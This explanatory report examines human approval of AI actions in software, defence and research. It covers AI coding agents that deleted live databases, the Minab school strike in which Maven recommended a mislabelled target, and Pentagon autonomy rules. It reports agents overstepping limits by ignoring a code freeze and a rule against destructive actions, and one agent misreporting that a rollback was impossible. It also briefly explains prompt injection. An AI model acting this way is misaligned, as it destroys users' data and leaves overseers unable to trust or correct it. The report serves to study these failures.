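# Human Approval of Highly Capable AI in Defence, Security and Scientific Research

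## What it means for an AI model to act without approval

Human approval of AI actions means that a person agrees to an action before an AI model takes it. Approval mattered little when models only produced text, because a reader could ignore it. Companies now sell models that run commands, edit databases and operate equipment. Armed forces, security agencies, AI companies and research laboratories are connecting these models to systems where one wrong action can kill people, open a network to attack or start a hazardous experiment. These organisations still disagree about how much a person should have to approve and how useful that approval is.

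In July 2025 an AI coding tool made by the company Replit deleted a user's live database without his approval. Users of the tool describe an app in ordinary English, and an AI model writes the code and runs it. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was trying it out. He had declared a freeze on all changes, and SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the tool to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

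Lemkin then asked the tool about recovering the data and accepted its answer that a rollback would not work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post from the next day, in which he reported that the rollback had worked. The technology site The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes.

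Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". The tool's own explanation, including the claim that it had "panicked", is much weaker evidence, because the same model had just got the rollback wrong and a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not the reason is true.

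The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. Lemkin concluded that users had no way to enforce a freeze, and by his account the agent broke it again seconds after he posted that. Masad's remedies were an automatic separation between test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the code. All three would help even if the model did not get better at following instructions.

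An *AI agent* here means an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a database or laboratory equipment. *Integration* means connecting a model to an organisation's data, tools or equipment so that its output can change something outside the conversation. An *unapproved action* is a change of this kind made without agreement from a person with authority over it, whether for that specific change or for all changes of its type.

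### Sign-off, supervision and prior authorisation

*Sign-off* is a named person's approval of a specific action before it happens, often called "human in the loop". A bank clerk works under sign-off if a large transfer cannot leave the bank until the manager has read it and initialled it. Under *supervision*, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as a driving instructor does with a second brake pedal. *Prior authorisation* covers a whole class of actions in advance, within stated limits. A parent who hands over a payment card with a weekly cap has authorised every purchase under the cap without seeing any of them. (The Pentagon sorts weapons by its own categories of autonomy, which do not map neatly onto these.)

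*Deployment scope* is the set of limits on who may use a model, for which tasks, with which tools and data, and for how long. A contractor's key card that opens only two floors and expires on Friday sets similar limits. *Monitoring* means recording and checking what a model does, either as it acts or afterwards.

These arrangements give the person different amounts of time to exercise control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Someone who signs off on an action can, at least in principle, take their time over that loop because the action waits, while a supervisor has to complete it with the action already running.

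In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). A supervisor ready to stop the agent would have had nine seconds to notice the command, understand it and intervene. Chin and colleagues say that people can lose control in this way to systems far below superintelligence, and the PocketOS incident fits that claim.

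### Not asked, asked without a real chance to judge, asked too broadly

People use "without human approval" for three situations that need different repairs.

In the Replit case nobody asked. Lemkin had even demanded to be asked, and the action went ahead without him.

In another kind of case, a person approves an action without the time or information to judge it. A manager who signs forty expense claims between two meetings has formally approved each one without time to check it. With AI agents, information is often scarcer than time, because the approver learns about the situation from the model requesting approval. If Replit's agent had asked Lemkin for permission to rebuild the database from scratch, saying that no rollback was possible, he would probably have agreed, and the record would show a proper approval. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough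 checking, makes this problem worse.

In other cases, somebody approved a broad class of actions in advance without foreseeing what it included. PocketOS is an example of this as well as of the problem seen at Replit. Its founder, Jer Crane, never agreed to a deletion, but the agent had found an access token, a digital key, with broad permissions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports Crane's account that the hosting company, Railway, accepted a single request that erased both the live data and the backups, with no confirmation step. Railway treated a request made with a valid key as sufficient authorization, even though Crane had not approved the deletion.

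A confirmation prompt would have helped Crane, but it does little for the manager with forty claims, because it adds one more to review. The fix for an over-broad key is a narrower one.

### Where a harmful action comes from

What causes a bad action is separate from why approval failed to stop it. Plain mistakes seem to be a common cause. In September 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to modify only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) traces the error to a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another elsewhere, which caused the agent to misjudge where the copy ended. In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes.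 He recovered them only because Dropbox kept old versions where the agent could not reach them.

An agent that misreads an instruction may still carry out its reading perfectly. For example, an owner tells it to "clear out last year's bookings", meaning that it should archive them, and the agent deletes them instead. No error message appears, because the deletion itself succeeded.

An attacker can also cause an agent to act without approval. Agents read web pages, emails and files as they work, and the model receives this content as text alongside the user's instructions. Someone who hides a command in a document can therefore sometimes get the agent to carry it out, a technique called prompt injection.

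Finally, a model can pursue its assigned task by means that its instructions forbid. The PocketOS incident looks like an example. A rule barred the agent from destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. During a routine job, it ran into a credential mismatch and deleted the storage volume to "fix" it. The text it produced afterwards, which includes the line "I should have asked you first", deserves the same doubt as the text from Replit's agent, but the evidence for the rule and the missing data does not depend on it. An agent can break such a rule without any hostile aim, simply because the forbidden step looks like a way to finish the task.

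It is hard to say how often any of this happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and we can't calculate a rate from known cases alone because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

Clearer instructions help prevent misreading but do little against an attacker or an agent that breaks rules it has already received. Limits on what the agent can reach help in all of these cases, and they saved Baude's lecture notes. They are not a guarantee, because a capable agent may look for gaps in them.

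### How long current models work alone

The jobs in these incidents were short, but highly capable models (those at or near the current frontier) can now do much longer ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks this with a "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that a model solves with 50% probability. It measures how hard the task is, and the model may need far less time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra writes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and that the more recent pace may have been faster. METR's November update,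 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Starting from twelve hours in early 2026, the 2019 to 2025 pace would give a horizon of about thirty hours by November, and the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports would give about sixty. Models' judgement lags behind. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at 80% success. At Anthropic,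 Claude took the lead in 26% of AI research and development work in September 2026, but none of the work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). A frontier model can thus often finish a software job that would take a person days, with nobody stepping in, provided that the job is well defined and someone can check the result.

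### Why the same mistake costs more in defence, security and research

Lemkin and Baude got their data back, but a television production apparently did not. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work after an agent was given access to the production server. People can still redo that work. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. A missile strike or the release of a pathogen is irreversible however good the records are. Leaking a secret is also irreversible, because nobody can recall it once it has left the network.

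An agent's speed matters more when someone else can respond to what it does. PocketOS had a bad weekend because of what an agent did in nine seconds. But if an agent wrongly attacks a foreign network, the people who run that network may respond before the agent's owner discovers the error. The owner could then correct the agent's error, but not the response to it.

These organisations also have strong reasons to give a model wide access. An intelligence analyst's assistant is generally more useful the more databases it can search, and a network defender's agent must be able to change settings on the machines it defends. The broad key that made one request so destructive at PocketOS was an oversight, but a security agency may buy a model specifically to use that kind of access.

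Secrecy can make failures harder to correct. Lemkin posted his screenshots on 18 July 2025, and within five days Masad had announced repairs. That correction depended on a customer who was free to complain in public, and a classified programme has none. Commercial secrecy has a similar but milder effect. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it unusual access. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", though METR had secured the right to disclose that the redactions existed. Anthropic concedes the general problem in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it proposes to publish, among other things, how well people oversee its agents'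 actions.

Many copies of one model can also make the same error. If two human reviewers each miss one dangerous request in a hundred, and their lapses are independent, both miss the same request about once in 10,000. Two copies of a model with the same miss rate share their training and therefore their blind spots. In the worst case they miss the same requests, and adding the second copy leaves the rate at one in a hundred. Real copies fall in between, because their outputs vary a little from run to run. An army or a laboratory network that installs one model at fifty sites therefore has much less protection against the same error recurring across sites than it would with a different person at each.

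### The case for integration

People connect models to live systems because it usually works. Lemkin had built a prototype in a few hours, and he went back to Replit the day after the deletion. Newsroom America reports that METR's study suggested AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In defence and security, speed can itself prevent harm, as when an agent closes a hole in a network at three in the morning while the administrator is asleep.

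People also get tired, misread instruments and delete databases, so the fair comparison is between the rate of harm with the model and the rate without it. Cyera's 188 cases cannot show which rate is higher, and neither can any other list that leaves out incidents caused by people. Requiring approval for every command also loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save, and a person who answers hundreds of prompts a day stops reading them.

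Competition gives organisations some reason to let AI act without approval, because those that wait may lose to rivals. Anthropic writes that it would expect its own figures to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of frontier work, which suggests that competition partly determines how much is delegated now. But competition justifies less than people claim. Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself, and complained that the industry was connecting agents to live infrastructure faster than it was building safeguards. Requiring confirmation for one destructive request and storing backups elsewhere would hardly have slowed PocketOS and Railway.

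## The Minab school strike: a target that people approved

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The US military has lawyers, reviewers and commanders who check a target before a strike. Everything published so far indicates that people approved this one, whereas the agents at Replit and PocketOS had acted without asking anyone. The military's records described the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for about ten years.

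### The strike and the death toll

The school was sending its pupils home because the war had started. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, quotes a teacher who was standing in the yard with her preschoolers at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the steps. The second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff moved some pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that room.

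The two best available counts of the dead rest on lists of names. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and the prosecutor of Minab County counted 156 in April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Most of the higher figures date from the first weeks. An NPR report carried in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says Iranian authorities gave at least 175. Iranian state media gave 168, which the prosecutor later revised to 156, although a CNN report carried by KEYT says state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. An Iranian health official said that about 40% of the bodies were unidentifiable at first, which may explain some of the differences.

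President Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", ProPublica reported. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March a preliminary military assessment had found the US at fault.

### How a planned target reaches a commander

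Military planners call a target "deliberate" if they select it in advance, using intelligence and satellite imagery. The compound in Minab would have been one, according to the former military leaders who describe the usual procedure in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Further details come from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. Put together, the steps run roughly like this:

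1. Intelligence analysts study a site and record what it is. The main database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.
2. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that it has built up over decades. Its officers work out the coordinates for each strike.
3. Military lawyers examine the list. Had anyone identified the site as a school, it would have come off at this point.
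4. In "target vetting", staff check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. This step is optional.
5. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at the targets again. If they notice something odd, they can send the site for a closer check by computer vision software, which compares satellite images taken at different times.
6. A commander decides whether to strike, and has to distinguish military objects from civilian ones.

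The lawyers, the last-minute reviewers and the commander can all be reading the same entry that an analyst made at the start. If that entry is wrong and nobody consults anything else, their three checks protect against the error about as well as one. The computer vision check has a similar weakness, because a person must notice an anomaly before anyone requests it. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested it for Minab.

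The law requires more than agreement with the file when someone approves a target. According to Human Rights Watch, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

### What Maven and Claude did

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is decision-support software, which gathers information and proposes options while a person formally decides. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project for sorting through drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven now combines radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to hit a target, and proposes how to carry out the attack, including which munitions to use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital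 and AI officer, said it replaced eight or nine separate systems, so that an officer can go from identifying a target to acting on it in one program.

Palantir added Anthropic's model Claude to its system in late 2024. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work, in a dispute over permitted uses.) Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. The two accounts are compatible, because Klare is describing the whole system, but neither establishes whether Claude handled the Minab file, or how.

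Maven's role is clearer, though it took months to come out. Albergotti reported in March that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, which would not include a building on a decades-old list. In September Bloomberg published an investigation citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg found that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. So Maven apparently passed the error in the old record on to the people making the decision, as a recommendation.

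Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports that The Decoder cites. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The first figure is for suggestions and the second is for strikes, and some of the sites had been on human-made lists for years, so the two figures don't show that people approved nearly everything Claude proposed. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

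A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure review time, because planning started long before the war and many people worked in parallel. The time per target also depends on the number of reviewers. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the staffing figures from Bloomberg's investigation, though his headline goes further than the article's findings. On Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut the staff of its civilian-harm units by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

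If that team had needed to review 1,000 targets in the final 48 hours, ten people working without sleep would have had about 29 minutes for each target, and one person would have had less than three. In fact, no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes, so the organisation could propose targets faster at the same time as it was losing people whose job was to question them.

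### What investigators have found

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Centcom received the findings in April, according to the CNN report carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July members of Congress demanded the release of the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections of 3 November. O'Connor found that the report was still unreleased on 26 November.

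A US official told the Associated Press, for a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Centcom has said publicly only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, and it could change when the report appears.

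With that caution, the accounts agree on many points. The Los Angeles Times found that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated the record. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and MARS, the automated replacement for MIDB, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

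The age of the imagery, the usual explanation for the mistake, seems to explain it only in part. The New York Times reported that the imagery in use was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Bloomberg described a 2018 satellite image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. If these reports are all correct, even the outdated imagery should have shown a school, and people either trusted the label or did not look closely. Newer imagery would help with that only if someone compared it with the label.

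Reuters found that the school was also visible online, with a website and a presence going back years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, The Business Standard).

It remains unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting. Centcom reviewed targets before the campaign, and a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for first-day strikes would be unthinkable. If staff skipped the vetting, making it compulsory could prevent a similar strike, but requiring the same check would not have prevented this one if they vetted the site and approved it.

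The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts, reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an Antiwar.com article, quotes the mission's description of the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and its conclusion that the US acted with recklessness. The mission treated the missing verification as part of the offence, so a formal approval did not count as a defence. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story in AsiaOne, reports the mission as saying that the US relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The leaked American accounts describe an out-of-date label on a building and mention no such person. Both explanations could be true,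 but they suggest different mistakes.

### Old records or too little time

No source shows that an AI system launched or ordered this strike. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though he had no published findings to rely on. Pentagon officials say that commanders decide on strikes and that Maven does not select or remove targets independently. The disagreement is about how much the software contributed to a bad human decision.

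Albergotti argues that people and their databases failed. Analysts missed the changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database, and AI would have been unlikely to make that error. An internet search would have been enough to find the information. Officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" rather than new technology. History partly supports this explanation. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

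For AI to have caught the mistake, someone would have had to build or switch on a tool that could find the school. Software that searches the web for every address on a target list is quite feasible, and some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. But the system in use handled this site and recommended an attack. According to 2024 Pentagon data quoted by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. That figure is old and measures a different task, since reading a school's website is much easier for a language model than recognising a camouflaged vehicle from the air.

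It is unclear whether the software lacked a check for outdated data or had one that was not switched on. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, writes in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that systems of this kind include functions to flag how recent the data are and to prompt further verification. On her account, running the system on old data without using these functions would breach the duty to take precautions. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Some Centcom staff, however, had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

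This is the best evidence for the other explanation, that machine speed and a smaller staff left too little time and too few people for approval to work. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worries in Klare's article that automation bias could turn approval into a formality. Bloomberg's sources described something close to this, saying that some personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar argument to Congress on 16 September. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control,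 because AI's growing part in identifying and recommending targets leaves less time for a person to intervene.

Speed alone does not explain the Minab strike. Several reviews over the years did not correct the record, even though nobody was then preparing a thousand strikes for a single day. People under pressure have also made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, which O'Connor describes as human error by overwhelmed personnel.

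The old record is the better-supported cause because several news organisations identified it separately, while the evidence about over-trust comes from one outlet's anonymous sources. Haste would not have put this building on the list without the wrong label. But people still had to act on the error, and the staff cuts and the pace explain fairly well why nobody stopped it. Maven seems to have made matters worse by turning a neglected entry into a current recommendation, which looks like something that somebody has already checked.

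More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the file. A reviewer who had half an hour with the same outdated entry would probably still have approved the strike, but a recent photograph might have led a reviewer to stop it even with only three minutes to decide.

### What Centcom changed

Since the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Planners use more public information and must refresh old targets more thoroughly before a strike.

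These changes address the right failure because they bring in evidence from outside the file. However, Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it flags a school, a person has to enter the correction, and the analyst's 2019 note was lost at that step. The new warnings could also encourage more of the misplaced trust seen in February. Staff who expected Maven to catch stale data before it was set up to do so may now take the absence of a warning as proof that a site is safe to hit.

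A simpler safeguard would be to show the commander who approves the strike the date of the latest image and the name of whoever last compared it with the label. This would take little work for buildings, which don't move and which planners have months to examine. It would not work for a missile launcher that moves every hour.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, would put more effort into what happens after a strike. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make that error faster. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Such a check after the Minab strike could have quickly protected other people, because the fault lay in databases that supplied many other targets. Some Pentagon personnel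 knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to Bloomberg. It is unclear how many of the 13,000 strikes took place before the new checks began.

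## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and human judgment

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US rule on how much a person must decide when a weapon can act by itself. The first version dates from 2012. The directive probably would not have stopped the Minab strike, because it governs weapons, and as far as anyone has reported, the missiles hit where planners had aimed them. The mistake was in the target list, which the directive hardly covers. In June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite and committees in Congress drafted their own rules, so the policy may change.

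### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. An *autonomous weapon system* can choose and attack targets without further human input once switched on. Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably fits this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but a person watches it and can step in. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards an aircraft is semi-autonomous if an operator chose that aircraft.

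The operator-supervised category closely matches supervision. A fully autonomous weapon operates under prior authorisation, since whoever launches it approves in advance any target it finds within its limits. The semi-autonomous category is similar to sign-off but looser, because an operator can approve a group of targets and let the weapon select which one to hit.

How a force uses a weapon also affects its category. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission while an operator supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. A change of orders could therefore turn the same aircraft from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The directive partly addresses this by generally requiring the same review for a weapon with both modes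 as for a fully autonomous one.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". In 2016 US diplomats at the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon.

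The sentence calls for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require approval for each strike. A person might study the area and decide to launch a weapon that then operates autonomously. The sentence also requires designers to make human judgment possible. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

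There is a decent case for leaving the required level of human judgment open, because no fixed level would suit every situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be sunk if they had to approve every shot. Planners who have watched a building for months can exercise much more judgment.

Nobody can tell when someone has broken the rule, because a reviewer with three minutes for each target and one with thirty could both claim an appropriate level of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new edition for keeping the old one's ambiguity. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

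### The senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before the military fields them, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. If engineers later change the algorithms, targets or intended setting so much that a weapon falls outside its original approval, it must go through the review again.

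These officials approve a type of weapon, possibly years before anyone knows whom it will be used against, and they never see a target. Their review can establish that a drone recognises tanks reliably in a desert, but not that the tanks on a particular road next spring will be enemy tanks.

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones are also exempt, as long as they select only equipment, not people, as targets. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Most of this is sensible, because an incoming rocket leaves no time to deliberate and shooting it down rarely harms a bystander.

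The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". In the 2026 defence act, Congress required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about a waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out, however, that the Pentagon need not report that it has extended a waiver beyond the period it first gave.

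The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover the CIA, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy network.

The rule permits a good deal more than the United States is known to have done. Just Security found no reports that the US military has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it hasn't.

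### A tank formation that scatters

The Pentagon's examples of a specific target group include "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Just Security describes a case in which that definition no longer fits the targets. A brigade spots such a formation from the air and launches a swarm of drones against it, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later.

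At launch this is a semi-autonomous attack, because a person chose the group. But if each tank can drive across country at 30 kilometres an hour, after five minutes it could be anywhere in an area of about 20 square kilometres around where the brigade saw it. After 20 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The search area is then sixteen times larger, which makes encountering a vehicle that nobody approved much more likely.

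If the drones have tracked each tank since launch, they are still attacking the targets the officer chose. But if they search the whole area for anything shaped like a tank, they are selecting the targets themselves, and the attack falls into the autonomous category even though the drones and the order haven't changed. Weapons in that category generally require a review before development, which can't be done once the drones are in flight. Just Security finds it unclear whether the drones may keep searching, and whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible for an unlawful attack.

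Beyond its definitions, the directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. For example, if the officer had approved an attack within two kilometres of the last sighting, drones that found no tanks there would have to request further input, or stop if the enemy was jamming the radio.

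But an officer who wrote "ten kilometres" would also satisfy the rule, while knowing almost nothing about who else was driving in those 314 square kilometres, because the directive sets no maximum area or age for the sighting. A commander could fix this without new technology by making the approval expire after a few minutes unless someone confirms where the tanks are, though some tanks would then get away.

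### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across defence and intelligence. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review every year after that. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reads it as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. (It also limits what AI vendors can do to systems they have sold, which belongs with the Anthropic dispute.)

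The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not contain the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to watch a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed".

That definition describes monitoring a system and correcting its mistakes afterwards. It would suit an agent that edits a database with good backups, because an administrator can restore deleted data, but it suits a missile badly because nobody can undo a strike. The definition has to cover every kind of AI in national security, including a lot of office software. The memorandum also keeps commanders responsible for lawful use and does not order the Pentagon to drop the old standard. But if the new directive relied on controllability alone, an officer could comply by watching a weapon and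 reporting afterwards what it had hit.

The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version of the directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may be late, or it may have finished the new version without publishing it. An earlier defence act requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress could know about a new version before the public does.

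### What Congress has drafted

Congress passes a defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes it as a framework that largely endorses autonomous weapons while setting conditions on them. The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds features that an inspector could look for:

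- Human operators must be able to supervise the system, with enough monitoring data to do so.
- They need a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that returns the system to manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must run an incident repository that covers failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The targeting records and the repository would probably help most. A stop button is of limited use to someone who doesn't know anything is wrong. A record of the data behind a target would let a reviewer find an outdated label before the strike, or let investigators find it within days afterwards. The repository could record cases where someone spotted a school in time, which otherwise leave no record outside the unit.

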